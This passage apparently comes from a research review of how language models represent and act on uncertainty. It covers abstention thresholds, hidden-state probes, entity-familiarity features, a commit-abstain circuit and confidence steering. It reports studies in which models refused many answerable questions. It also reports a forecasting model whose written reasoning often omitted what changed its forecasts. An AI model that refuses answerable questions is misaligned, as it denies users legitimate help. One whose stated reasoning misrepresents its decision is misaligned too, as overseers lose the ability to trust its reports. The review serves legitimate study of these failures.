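A constant abstention rate can be reasonable for a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance. With the extra line, the final version of OLMo 3 7B behaved this way on 483 of the 500 questions, and when Moon told it never to abstain, it got only 32% of those right. This explanation does not work without the extra line, where the average abstention rate of the 12 checkpoints fell by 5.5 points as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. On an average of 13.5% of questions, and 40% for one checkpoint, the model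 declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a higher one. A model that follows the rule with fixed beliefs could not do this. (Random variation could account for some of these reversals, and the stated threshold might itself change a model's beliefs.)

Moon also tested whether the models would follow the rule without having to estimate their own confidence. For 50 questions, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching perfectly between answering and abstaining. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18.

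Poor self-knowledge is therefore not the only obstacle. Phi-4 scored 0.31 on this test and Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, so both could to some extent apply a threshold to a probability. But neither changed its abstention rate much when it had to judge its own answers. Some of the small models relied considerably on their own assessment of the answer even when the prompt stated its probability.

Moon found only a weak link between stated confidence and the decision to answer. The models answered 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above t than when it was below, and this difference disappeared under another grading method. Kumaran found a stronger link, but in much larger models that were judging an existing answer. Moon's models had to produce an answer and decide whether to give it in a single reply. Their stated confidence was nearly always close to the maximum, which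 left little variation for predicting whether they would answer.

The models had enough information to do better at t = 0.5. Applying that threshold to their recalibrated P(True) scores kept 46% of the answers and gained 0.092 points per question over always abstaining. With the extra line, the models answered only 7% of the questions and gained 0.025, although 82% of those answers were right. Moon found no clear evidence that P(True) was better at picking out right answers when both methods answered the same number of questions, so most of its advantage probably came from answering more. At t = 0.75, the gains were 0.012 with P(True) and 0.008 with the extra line, too close to tell apart.

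## What classifiers trained on hidden states detect

A model's stated confidence and its decisions to abstain both depend on how post-training taught it to write. Researchers can instead compute a confidence score directly from the hidden states. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues did this with P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an output to a language model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

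P(IK) is a learned value function. If the model gets 20 of 30 sampled answers to a question right, the training loss for that question is lowest when the extra output is 2/3. This is the expected reward if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The question corresponds to AlphaZero's board position, and the answer corresponds to the rest of the game. P(IK) also has the usual weakness of a value function. It worked well on questions like those in its training data and generalized partly to other tasks, but its calibration was worse there.

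### Training and testing a probe

A probe normally leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher runs the model on many questions, records the hidden state h at one layer and one token, and labels each case, for example 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The simplest probe is

P(right) = σ(w · h + b),

where training sets the vector w and the number b to minimise the log loss. The vector w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

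A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can almost always fit 84 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so it has to be tested on other examples. Even the test score can be too high if the researcher tries every layer and reports the best one. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured this effect by randomly shuffling the labels of 84 names and repeating the whole search for the best layer. The best AUROC averaged about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for chance, and in one shuffle out of twenty it exceeded 0.72 to 0.74, depending on the model.

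If a probe does well on new examples, the hidden states contain information that separates the two groups, but that information may not be about correctness. For example, if a model gets most chemistry questions wrong and most sports questions right, a probe that detects only the topic will predict errors quite well on a test with the same mixture of topics. The model may also not use the information the probe detects. Testing whether it does requires changing the hidden states, as in Kumaran's steering experiment.

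In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe of this kind on the hidden states a model computed while reading true and false statements. In 2024, Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Paris" in a longer sentence about the capital of France, and that probes trained on one dataset often failed on another.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of six chat models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and report that they predicted whether an answer was correct with about 75% accuracy. That figure means little unless we know how often the model answers correctly. On trivia questions, a classifier that used Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden state at the first token of the answer was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for always guessing the more common outcome. For Gemma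 2 9B, the figures were 78.5% and 73.5%. For LLaMA 3 8B, asking the model for a confidence score when it could see its own answer was more accurate (78.9%) than using its hidden states (75.9%), although Liu and colleagues describe asking for such scores as a poor alternative.

### Two kinds of error

A probe may be able to detect some errors and not others, depending on how the model produced them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, illustrate this with two people. Given the words "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", a model that has learned nothing about her may continue with "Portland". Given the same words about Barack Obama, it may continue with "Chicago", because the two names often appear together in its training text, although he was born in Honolulu. The second error draws on the same learned link that would help the model complete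 a true sentence about Obama and Chicago. (The paper's example of a true sentence is that he studied there. In fact he taught there and took his degrees elsewhere, but "worked in Chicago" would make the same point.)

Cheang and colleagues tested this on real errors by having two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, complete 12,293 factual queries about people. The answer to each query was the name of the person's father, mother or spouse, or the person's date of birth. The researchers left out facts such as citizenship, which a model can often guess from the name.

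They then sorted the wrong answers by whether these depended on the person's name. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers blocked attention to the name and compared the model's probabilities for the next token before (P) and after (Q), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

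The divergence is 0 if blocking attention changes nothing, and at most log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% when it can attend to "Barack Obama" and 5% when it cannot. If we lump all other continuations together, the divergence is 0.33. If blocking attention to "Brenda Johnston" lowers the probability of "Portland" from 10% to 8%, the divergence is 0.0006.

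A wrong answer counted as an associated error if its divergence was above the average for right answers, and as an unassociated error otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so associated errors made up 16% of its wrong answers.

When Llama answered correctly, its early layers built up information about the person at the tokens of the name, its middle layers passed this information to the last token of the prompt, and its later layers turned it into an answer. The same happened in associated errors. In unassociated errors, little information about the person reached the last token, so the hidden states there stayed similar across queries. Their average cosine similarity at layer 25 was about 0.5, compared with 0.2 each for correct answers and associated errors. This resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues found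 on unfamiliar inputs.

The next table gives the AUROC for distinguishing Llama's correct answers from each kind of error. The first three rows are probes, each trained separately for the two kinds of error.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
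| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Page views detected unassociated errors slightly better than answer probability did, although they contain no information about the model. On associated errors, neither was better than chance. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 on these errors, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, but it would be a poor warning system. At a threshold of 0.5, detection caught 87% of unassociated errors while flagging 7.5% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% while flagging 32% of correct answers. Mistral showed the same pattern, with last-token probe AUROCs of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated ones.

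Some of this similarity follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the name as strongly as a typical right answer does. A probe that relied only on that dependence was bound to fail on these errors, but one that detected truth in the hidden states would have succeeded, whatever the model's answer depended on. The sorting is therefore a fair test of whether there is a separate signal of truth, and the results show only a weak one.

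Associated errors are more common for well-known people. The paper divides subjects into low, middle and high popularity by views. In the least-viewed group, roughly a third of subjects, the model answered 5% of queries correctly and made unassociated errors on 94%. In the most-viewed group, it answered 52% correctly and made unassociated errors on 34% and associated errors on 14%. Associated errors, which probes mostly miss, were therefore nearly three in ten of the errors about popular subjects, compared with about one in a hundred for obscure subjects.

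Cheang and colleagues also trained a version of Llama to refuse, using 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 right answers left unchanged. It refused 82% of new queries that had led to unassociated errors. Another version, trained on associated errors instead, refused only 33% of new queries that had led to associated errors. The first version also refused 28% of queries with associated errors and 29.5% of those that Llama had originally answered correctly. It had learned to decline when the person was unfamiliar, and when the person was familiar it refused about as often whether the original answer was right or wrong.

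### Familiar names and reliable answers

These results fit the view that probes detect only whether the model recognises a name. Brzezinka tested recognition and accuracy separately in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones in each category. Brzezinka asked who or what each name referred to and read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything.

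A linear probe distinguished famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.988 in every category and for every model, from 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The probe could have detected invented names by their odd spelling, so its AUROC of at least 0.998 for famous versus obscure athletes is more convincing. It distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones less well (0.82 to 0.91), as one would expect of a signal that mostly measures familiarity.

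Brzezinka got nearly as good a result without training a probe at all, by measuring how widely activity spreads over the neurons of a layer. If a_i is the activation of neuron i, its share of the activity is p_i = a_i² / Σ a_j², and the effective number of active neurons is

1 / Σ p_i².

The effective number is 4 for four equal activations and 1.7 for activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1. At the best layer, the better of two measures, the effective number and the entropy of the shares, separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98.

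The models could recognise a name and still answer inaccurately. All four separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but under a strict standard the largest model answered correctly in all five attempts for only 19 of the 42 famous athletes, and the smallest for none. Under a more lenient standard that ignored harmless omissions, the counts were 33 and 6. For example, the small models often identified the footballer Robert Lewandowski correctly and then credited him with a world championship he never won.

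Predicting which famous athletes a model would get wrong was much harder. In cases with at least eight athletes the model got right and eight it got wrong, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, with no consistent pattern across models and standards. The highest value came from the 11-billion-parameter model, which got nine athletes wrong and 33 right. Brzezinka calls this result only suggestive, which seems right given how high the best layer can score on shuffled labels even with twice as many names.

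Semantic entropy appears to predict correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87, and Brzezinka concludes that it succeeds where the activation measures fail. But its score comes from a different test than theirs. That test covers all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so a method can score well on it just by detecting unfamiliar names.

The Bielik models' hidden states carried a signal that a name was unfamiliar, but the models gave only two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 answers about athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged refusals. Given the same prompts, though, Gemma 4 12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of the invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and only 7 of the famous ones. Since the signal was available in both, the difference probably comes from how each company trained its models.

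### Specific answers about invented people

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested whether language models fall back on less specific claims when they know little about a subject. For example, a speaker who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper can still say that he is Australian, or simply a cyclist. The retreat is named after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as the conversation requires but assert only what they have grounds for.

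The experiments used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public collection of text. Familiarity could therefore be checked by counting how often each name appeared in the training data. In the samples checked, real names typically appeared hundreds of times and invented ones at most twice. A probe at the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. A second probe, at the last token before the answer, predicted whether the model was about to give a specific answer such as "Victoria" or a general one such as "a region in Australia".

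The models therefore had internal signals for both the unfamiliar name and the coming choice, but they overwhelmingly gave specific answers even about invented people. Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities of prewritten completions, in case the models had committed to a specific answer too early. The larger models still gave a wrong specific completion a higher probability than a correct general one. The smallest model gave the general completions a higher probability, perhaps because they consist of common words.

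We should expect this from base models. Someone who writes "Allan Peiper was born in" nearly always knows the place, just as obituary writers know the birthday, so the most probable continuation names a specific place. The experiment shows that pretraining does not connect the signal of unfamiliarity to more cautious wording, but not whether post-training would.

### Predicting one's own errors

Probes might also detect that a question is hard for any model. In that case, a second model with no access to the first one's hidden states should predict the first one's errors equally well. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict both their own success and each other's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Fine-tuning the whole model lets it use any information in its own hidden states.

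Given only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's success with 78.2% accuracy. Xiao and colleagues infer that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness, but this is weak evidence. Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate as either predictor. A useful private signal could help rank questions by likelihood of success without changing many yes-or-no predictions. The models also wrote long responses, averaging 198 tokens, and the outcome may have depended on reasoning that neither predictor could foresee from the question.

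When the predictors also saw the response, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge (it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right), which can let it recognise wrong answers from either model.

Their most useful predictor was a Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the records of eight models. It predicted whether Gemma3-27B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 when trained only on Gemma's record. For Llama3.1-8B's answers, the figures were 0.890 and 0.857. So a small model can judge a larger one's answers fairly well from the text alone, and it improves by learning which kinds of question and answer tend to go wrong across many models. A model's hidden states may still contain information about whether its answer is right that isn't in the text, but a probe's AUROC of 0.85 is not evidence of this until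 someone compares it with the AUROC of another model that reads the same text.

### Failures on new datasets

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that some detectors score highly by using a simple shortcut, which is to recognise the type of task. They examined RAGTruth, a dataset in which models answer questions from documents, summarise articles or turn structured data into prose, and annotators mark statements that the source does not support. LLaMA-2 7B made such errors in 86% of its responses based on structured data, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

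A detector can exploit this difference without judging individual responses. Suppose a dataset has two tasks of equal size, with errors in 80% of responses to one and 20% to the other. A detector that flags everything from the first task has an AUROC of 0.8² + ½ · (2 · 0.8 · 0.2) = 0.8 on the whole dataset, but only 0.5 within each task. The second term in the sum counts ties as half.

Dubanowska and colleagues applied the same rule to RAGTruth, flagging every response based on structured data and no others. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.70 for Azaria and Mitchell's method and 0.73 to 0.75 for ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that uses attention and the changes between layers. Within each of the three tasks, the token-level version of ReDeEP scored between 0.40 and 0.64. A linear probe could also detect perfectly from the hidden states whether the prompt contained structured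 data, so any detector trained on those states could easily use this shortcut.

Simple linear probes did somewhat better within tasks, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69. But when Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset, all of them were close to chance. The linear probe scored 0.51, ReDeEP 0.52 and Azaria and Mitchell's method 0.55. They also cite a 2024 critique by Levinstein and Herrmann, which found that negating the test sentences reduced the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's method to chance. A probe that detects truth should classify "Paris is not in Spain" as accurately as "Paris is in France".

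Probes for familiarity transfer much better between categories. Brzezinka's probes worked almost perfectly across writers, musicians and athletes, with an AUROC of at least 0.985, but a probe trained on cities and tested on athletes scored only 0.64 in one model. Much of this difficulty came from the prompts, which asked "what is" about cities and "who is" about people. When Brzezinka used the same wording for both, a probe trained on writers recognised famous cities with an AUROC of at least 0.999, though transfer from cities to writers remained weaker, at 0.82 to 0.98. A change in wording unrelated to familiarity can therefore make even a familiarity probe fail.

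### Probes of forecasting models

Forecasting offers a different kind of test, because a model cannot simply recall the outcome of an event that lies after its training data. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained by reinforcement learning to predict news events from articles in its prompt. It writes out its reasoning before it answers, so a single token may not hold everything relevant. Their probes therefore combine the hidden states x_1, …, x_N from the whole text, either by plain averaging or by a weighted average,

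Σ a_i x_i, with a = softmax(x_1 · q, …, x_N · q),

where training also chooses the vector q, which determines the tokens that count most. A third version uses the way pairs of features vary together across the text.

Sarfati and colleagues report that the probes had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the model's stated confidence, and that the same was true for two general-purpose GLM models. Some of that advantage comes from training on thousands of labelled forecasts, from which a probe will at least learn how often the model is right. A constant score equal to that rate already has an ECE of zero on similar questions. Sarfati and colleagues also found that forecasts were most accurate when the prompt contained the correct answer, so a probe could do well by detecting whether the articles in the prompt gave the answer.

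Sarfati and colleagues also compared the probes with the model's written reasoning by removing articles from the prompt and recording how the forecast, the reasoning and the probe's output changed. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect on the forecast, the reasoning did not reflect the change. Across all cases, the size of the forecast change had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the change in the reasoning and 0.57 with the change in the probe's output. The probes also predicted the direction of the forecast change 84% of the time.

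The paper calls these probes "lie detectors", but the evidence does not show that they detect lying. A forecast can depend on an article that the written reasoning omits, even if the model is not trying to deceive, and the probe detects only that something relevant to the forecast has changed. Sarfati and colleagues also found that the answer and confidence of a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, were largely determined before it began to reason, so its written reasoning may often have had little influence on its forecasts. The experiment removed articles from the prompt but did not directly alter the hidden states, so its correlations do not establish that the forecast depends on the features the probe reads.

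## Experiments that alter a model's internal signals

A signal that a probe detects could predict a model's answers without affecting them, so researchers change the signal and see whether the answers change.

Researchers can amplify an internal signal or remove it. If amplifying the signal makes a model decline to answer, the signal can cause declining, but the model may not rely on it in normal use. If removing the signal makes the model decline less often, the model was relying on it.

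### Extracting and changing a feature

Researchers first need a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the signal. Kumaran found one for stated confidence by subtracting one average hidden state from another. A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of directions at once, and nobody has to specify what they should represent. It is a small network that rewrites each hidden state x as

x ≈ b + Σ a_j d_j,

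where b is a constant, each d_j is a fixed direction, and the strength a_j is zero for nearly all the directions. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the number of strengths above zero. Each direction is a feature, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts on which its strength is above zero.

Researchers amplify a feature by adding a multiple of its direction, d_j, to the hidden state. They remove it by subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along d_j. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 4) and d_j is (1, 0), adding 5d_j gives (8, 4) and removing the feature gives (0, 4).

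### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that respond to whether a model knows about something. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

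They scored each feature by the share of known names that activated it minus the share of unknown names that did, or the reverse for features that respond to unknown names. They ranked the features by their lowest score across the four categories, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low. The best features came from the middle layers. One was active on LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

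These features resemble the familiarity signals that Brzezinka found in Bielik, but Ferrando and colleagues also changed them. They asked the smaller model's chat version 100 questions about unknown names, some of which it normally declined. Amplifying the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to nearly 100% in all four categories, and removing that feature from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Amplifying the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it had declined when unmodified.

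The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet altering them changed refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to have produced the signal, and post-training seems to have connected it to refusing. This fits with Srinivas and colleagues, who found that base models had a signal for unfamiliar names but gave specific answers anyway.

The unknown-name feature also affects how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads normally move facts about a person from the name to the end of the prompt. Amplifying the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was well known. This may partly explain why so little information about unfamiliar people reached the last token in Cheang and colleagues' study.

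Ferrando and colleagues amplified the feature by adding a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, while Kumaran's vector was 12% as long as the hidden state. If the longer vector is at right angles to the original state, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.45 (1/√5) with that state. The later layers may never have received anything like it in training, so some of the extra refusals could come from general disruption. Removing the feature is a smaller change and is better evidence that the model normally relies on it. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

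The researchers also searched an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model for a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones, excluding refusals. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. Like probe results, this finding is only a correlation.

### A default towards declining

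*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, and found that the model declines to answer by default. According to the researchers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about something the model knows activates a pool of features that inhibit this default, so the model can answer.

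Michael Jordan's name, for example, activates the features for familiar names, which suppress the model's default of declining to answer, so it answers. Nothing suppresses the default for Michael Batkin, a made-up person, so the model declines. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude gave a false answer instead of declining when the researchers artificially added signals of familiarity to the Batkin question.

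A system that declines unless it detects something familiar avoids a problem that affected the image classifiers. It only has to recognise what was in its training data, whereas a system that answers by default needs a detector for every kind of unfamiliar input, including kinds that nobody foresaw. Declining by default can still fail if an unfamiliar input activates the features for familiar ones.

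The check can also fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. His name is familiar enough to suppress the default, so the model can invent an answer when asked for a detail it never learned, such as the title of one of his papers. The check would also miss errors of false association, which are most common for well-known people.

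These case studies of individual prompts show that the mechanism exists, but not what share of the model's false answers it causes. Whether the model declines to answer also depends on more than what it knows. An Anthropic post on Transformer Circuits Thread describes a prompt that led the model to play a preschool child, which strengthened its "I don't know" features even though it normally knew the answer.

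### The margin between answering and declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters decide whether to answer a question or abstain. They used 1,000 questions from each of three collections, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concerned unsolved problems or future events, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or came with a set of documents that lacked a necessary one.

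The researchers listed 17 tokens that typically begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Insufficient", and treated every other token as the beginning of an answer. If z_t is the logit of token t at the start of the response, the margin is

Δ = (highest z_t among answering tokens) − (highest z_t among declining tokens).

If "The" has a logit of 12 and "Unfortunately" has 10.7, the margin is 1.3, which makes "The" e^1.3, or about 3.7, times as probable. A positive margin favours answering over declining. The sign of this first-token margin matched whether the model went on to answer or decline in 97.6% of cases.

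The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the models and collections. But it favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models have the signal they need but do not act on it.

But the opposite mistake was just as common, with the margin favouring declining on 29% of the answerable questions by the paper's figures. Qwen 3.5 9B answered only 11% of the unanswerable questions, the lowest rate of any model, but it also declined 45% of the answerable ones. Gemma 3 4B answered 41% of the unanswerable questions and declined 25% of the answerable ones. An AUROC of 0.811 leaves considerable overlap between the two kinds of question, so any threshold would produce many errors of one kind or the other.

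### Finding the components behind the decision

A language model's last hidden state is the sum of what its attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the other main part of each layer) have added to it. The margin is therefore also a sum,

Δ = κ + Σ v_k,

where v_k is the direct contribution of component k and κ collects a few constant terms. To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the output of each candidate by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They kept the model's own weights fixed and trained only the gates, in three phases:

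1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those gates, they continued the training with an added pressure that pushed every gate open.
3. Starting again from the gates of the first phase, they continued with a pressure that pushed every gate closed.

A component helps to separate the two kinds of question if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and hinders the separation if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Most components in a model did neither. The paper's "commit-abstain circuit" consisted of a median of 5.2% of the components, each of which had the same role in at least eight of ten repetitions.

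The paper labels components whose gates stay open "commitment-promoting" and those whose gates stay closed "abstention-promoting". These labels can mislead, because the gates depend on the difference between a component's contributions to the two kinds of question. The second row below is the paper's example, and the other two follow from the same rule.

| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Gate | Label |
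|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | +0.3 | Stays open | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | Stays closed | Abstention-promoting |
| 0 | −1.2 | Stays open | Commitment-promoting |

The second component pushes the model towards answering every question, most strongly the unanswerable ones. The third pushes the model towards declining exactly when it should, yet this component counts as commitment-promoting.

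The evidence on timing depends only partly on these labels. Nguyen and colleagues added up the contributions from the first layer to the last for two groups of unanswerable questions, those the models declined and those they answered. In both groups, the total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers. It then fell sharply for the questions the models declined. For the questions they answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to change the decision. They describe this as an early build-up of commitment followed by a late correction that is often too weak. But v_k measures only a component's direct effect on the final logits, and early components may affect the output mainly by passing information to later ones.

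### Removing and amplifying the components

Removing the commitment-promoting components made models decline less, although they should have declined more if the labels were accurate. On average, models switched from declining to answering on 31.7% of the test questions and switched the other way on only 3.4%. The margin's AUROC also fell by 0.17, compared with 0.069 when the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen components, so this group matters for telling the two kinds of question apart. Components like the third one in the table might explain the direction of the switches.

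After the abstention-promoting components were removed, the models switched to answering on 17.1% of questions and to declining on 7.8%, which is closer to the expected result. But two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, account for more than half of the switches to answering, and four of the ten models switched to declining more often than to answering.

Amplifying the components by up to a factor of three gave results that matched the labels, but with a side effect:

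| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify "abstention-promoting" components | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Amplify "commitment-promoting" components | 41.8% | 21.0% |

In both cases, the intervention reduced one kind of error but added about as many of the other. It changed how readily the models answered, but hardly made them better at choosing when to answer.

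The researchers also tried factors of up to 1,000. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components this much nearly eliminated needless refusals, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones never eliminated unsupported answers. They take this as evidence that the correcting signal is inherently weaker. At a factor of 1,000, however, the amplified output far outweighs everything else in the hidden state. The later layers receive an input far outside anything in their training, so their response may reveal little about normal use.

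### A separate decision rule

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether to answer a question, giving it the separate contributions v_k of the circuit's components instead of their sum. It decided correctly on 81.4% of test questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the rule of answering whenever the margin is positive. A similar network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit was right on about 69%, no better than the simple rule, so the improvement depended on which components were used.

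Most of the gain came from fewer needless refusals. The share of answerable questions that were refused fell from 32% to 13%. The overall accuracy implies that the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from about 30% to 25%, a modest improvement for a method meant to address unsupported answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the new rule, because its threshold was fitted to labelled questions while the old rule's was fixed at zero. But AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, rose too, from 0.782 to 0.864.

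Like a probe, the trained rule only reads the model's internal state. HaMI, an existing detector trained on full hidden states, was correct about 79% of the time. Semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of only about 0.53, probably because it measures whether answers vary, and a model can decline an unanswerable question the same way every time. The trained rule also beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points on two collections it had not been trained on. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the whole procedure on models with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

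The accuracy gain was about 22 points on questions with no established answer, but only 7 to 8 points on questions that came with passages or documents. Questions about unsolved problems and future events have a recognisable style, so a classifier could do well on them without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. The "right" decision is also sometimes debatable. In one of the paper's two case studies, the question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B said that they could, and this counted as an unsupported answer. In the other, a passage stated that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to parliament, and the question asked many of whose key figures had. Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which also counted as an error, although it comes close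 to correcting the question's false premise.

The study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthday for a real person. A model that reliably detects when a document is missing could still make up a birthday.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model's internal estimate of its accuracy might also not influence the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the two signals in three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked a model only to solve a problem, and another asked it only to rate its chance of solving it. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations under the first prompt to predict how often it got each problem right in 50 attempts, and a second probe on its activations under the other prompt to predict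 the confidence it stated.

On new problems, the two probes explained 55% of the variation in Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy and 85% of the variation in its stated confidence. But their directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Moving a hidden state 10 units along the confidence direction would therefore change its position along the accuracy direction by less than 0.4.

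Two signals can be related even if the cosine between their probes' directions is low. If two numbers in the hidden state always rose and fell together, one probe could read the first and another the second. The probes' directions would be at right angles, but their predictions would agree perfectly. Miao and Ungar recognised this problem and compared sets of ten directions for each signal. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees between random sets.

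Another method gave a less clear separation. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average hidden state for low stated confidence from the average for high confidence, and did the same for accuracy. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26. With a third prompt, which asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, so the directions were partly opposed. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination". However, the prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they generally read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The change may come from the instruction to do both tasks rather than from any reasoning.

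The confidence direction did affect the confidence that the models stated. Miao and Ungar built a steering vector from hidden states recorded when a model stated high and low confidence on the same question, so differences in question difficulty could not influence it. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence was 45%. Adding the vector, scaled to three-quarters of the hidden state's typical length, raised it to 86%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 18%. Vectors from the base models also changed the stated confidence of the chat versions, much as Ferrando and colleagues' base-model features had affected chat models' refusals.

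They then used the probe to set the steering strength. For each problem, the probe estimated the model's accuracy, and they chose the strength that would make the model state a confidence close to that estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral. The steered model mostly repeats the probe's estimate, so someone who only wants a calibrated number could use the probe directly.

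Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain the information needed to state accurate confidence and fail only to express it. The steering results show that stated confidence can change separately from the probe's estimate. But the probe compared different problems, so it may partly have learned which types of problem are hard. Miao and Ungar also leave open whether the separation holds in larger models. When a model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same response, stronger steering of the rating also made its solutions less accurate, so their method uses a separate run for each task.

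## Training language models to express uncertainty

Miao and Ungar's steering method needs a probe and an extra run of the model for every question. Training could instead permanently change what a model says, and researchers have tried this with both example answers and rewards. But some ordinary kinds of training make false or overconfident answers more common.

### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

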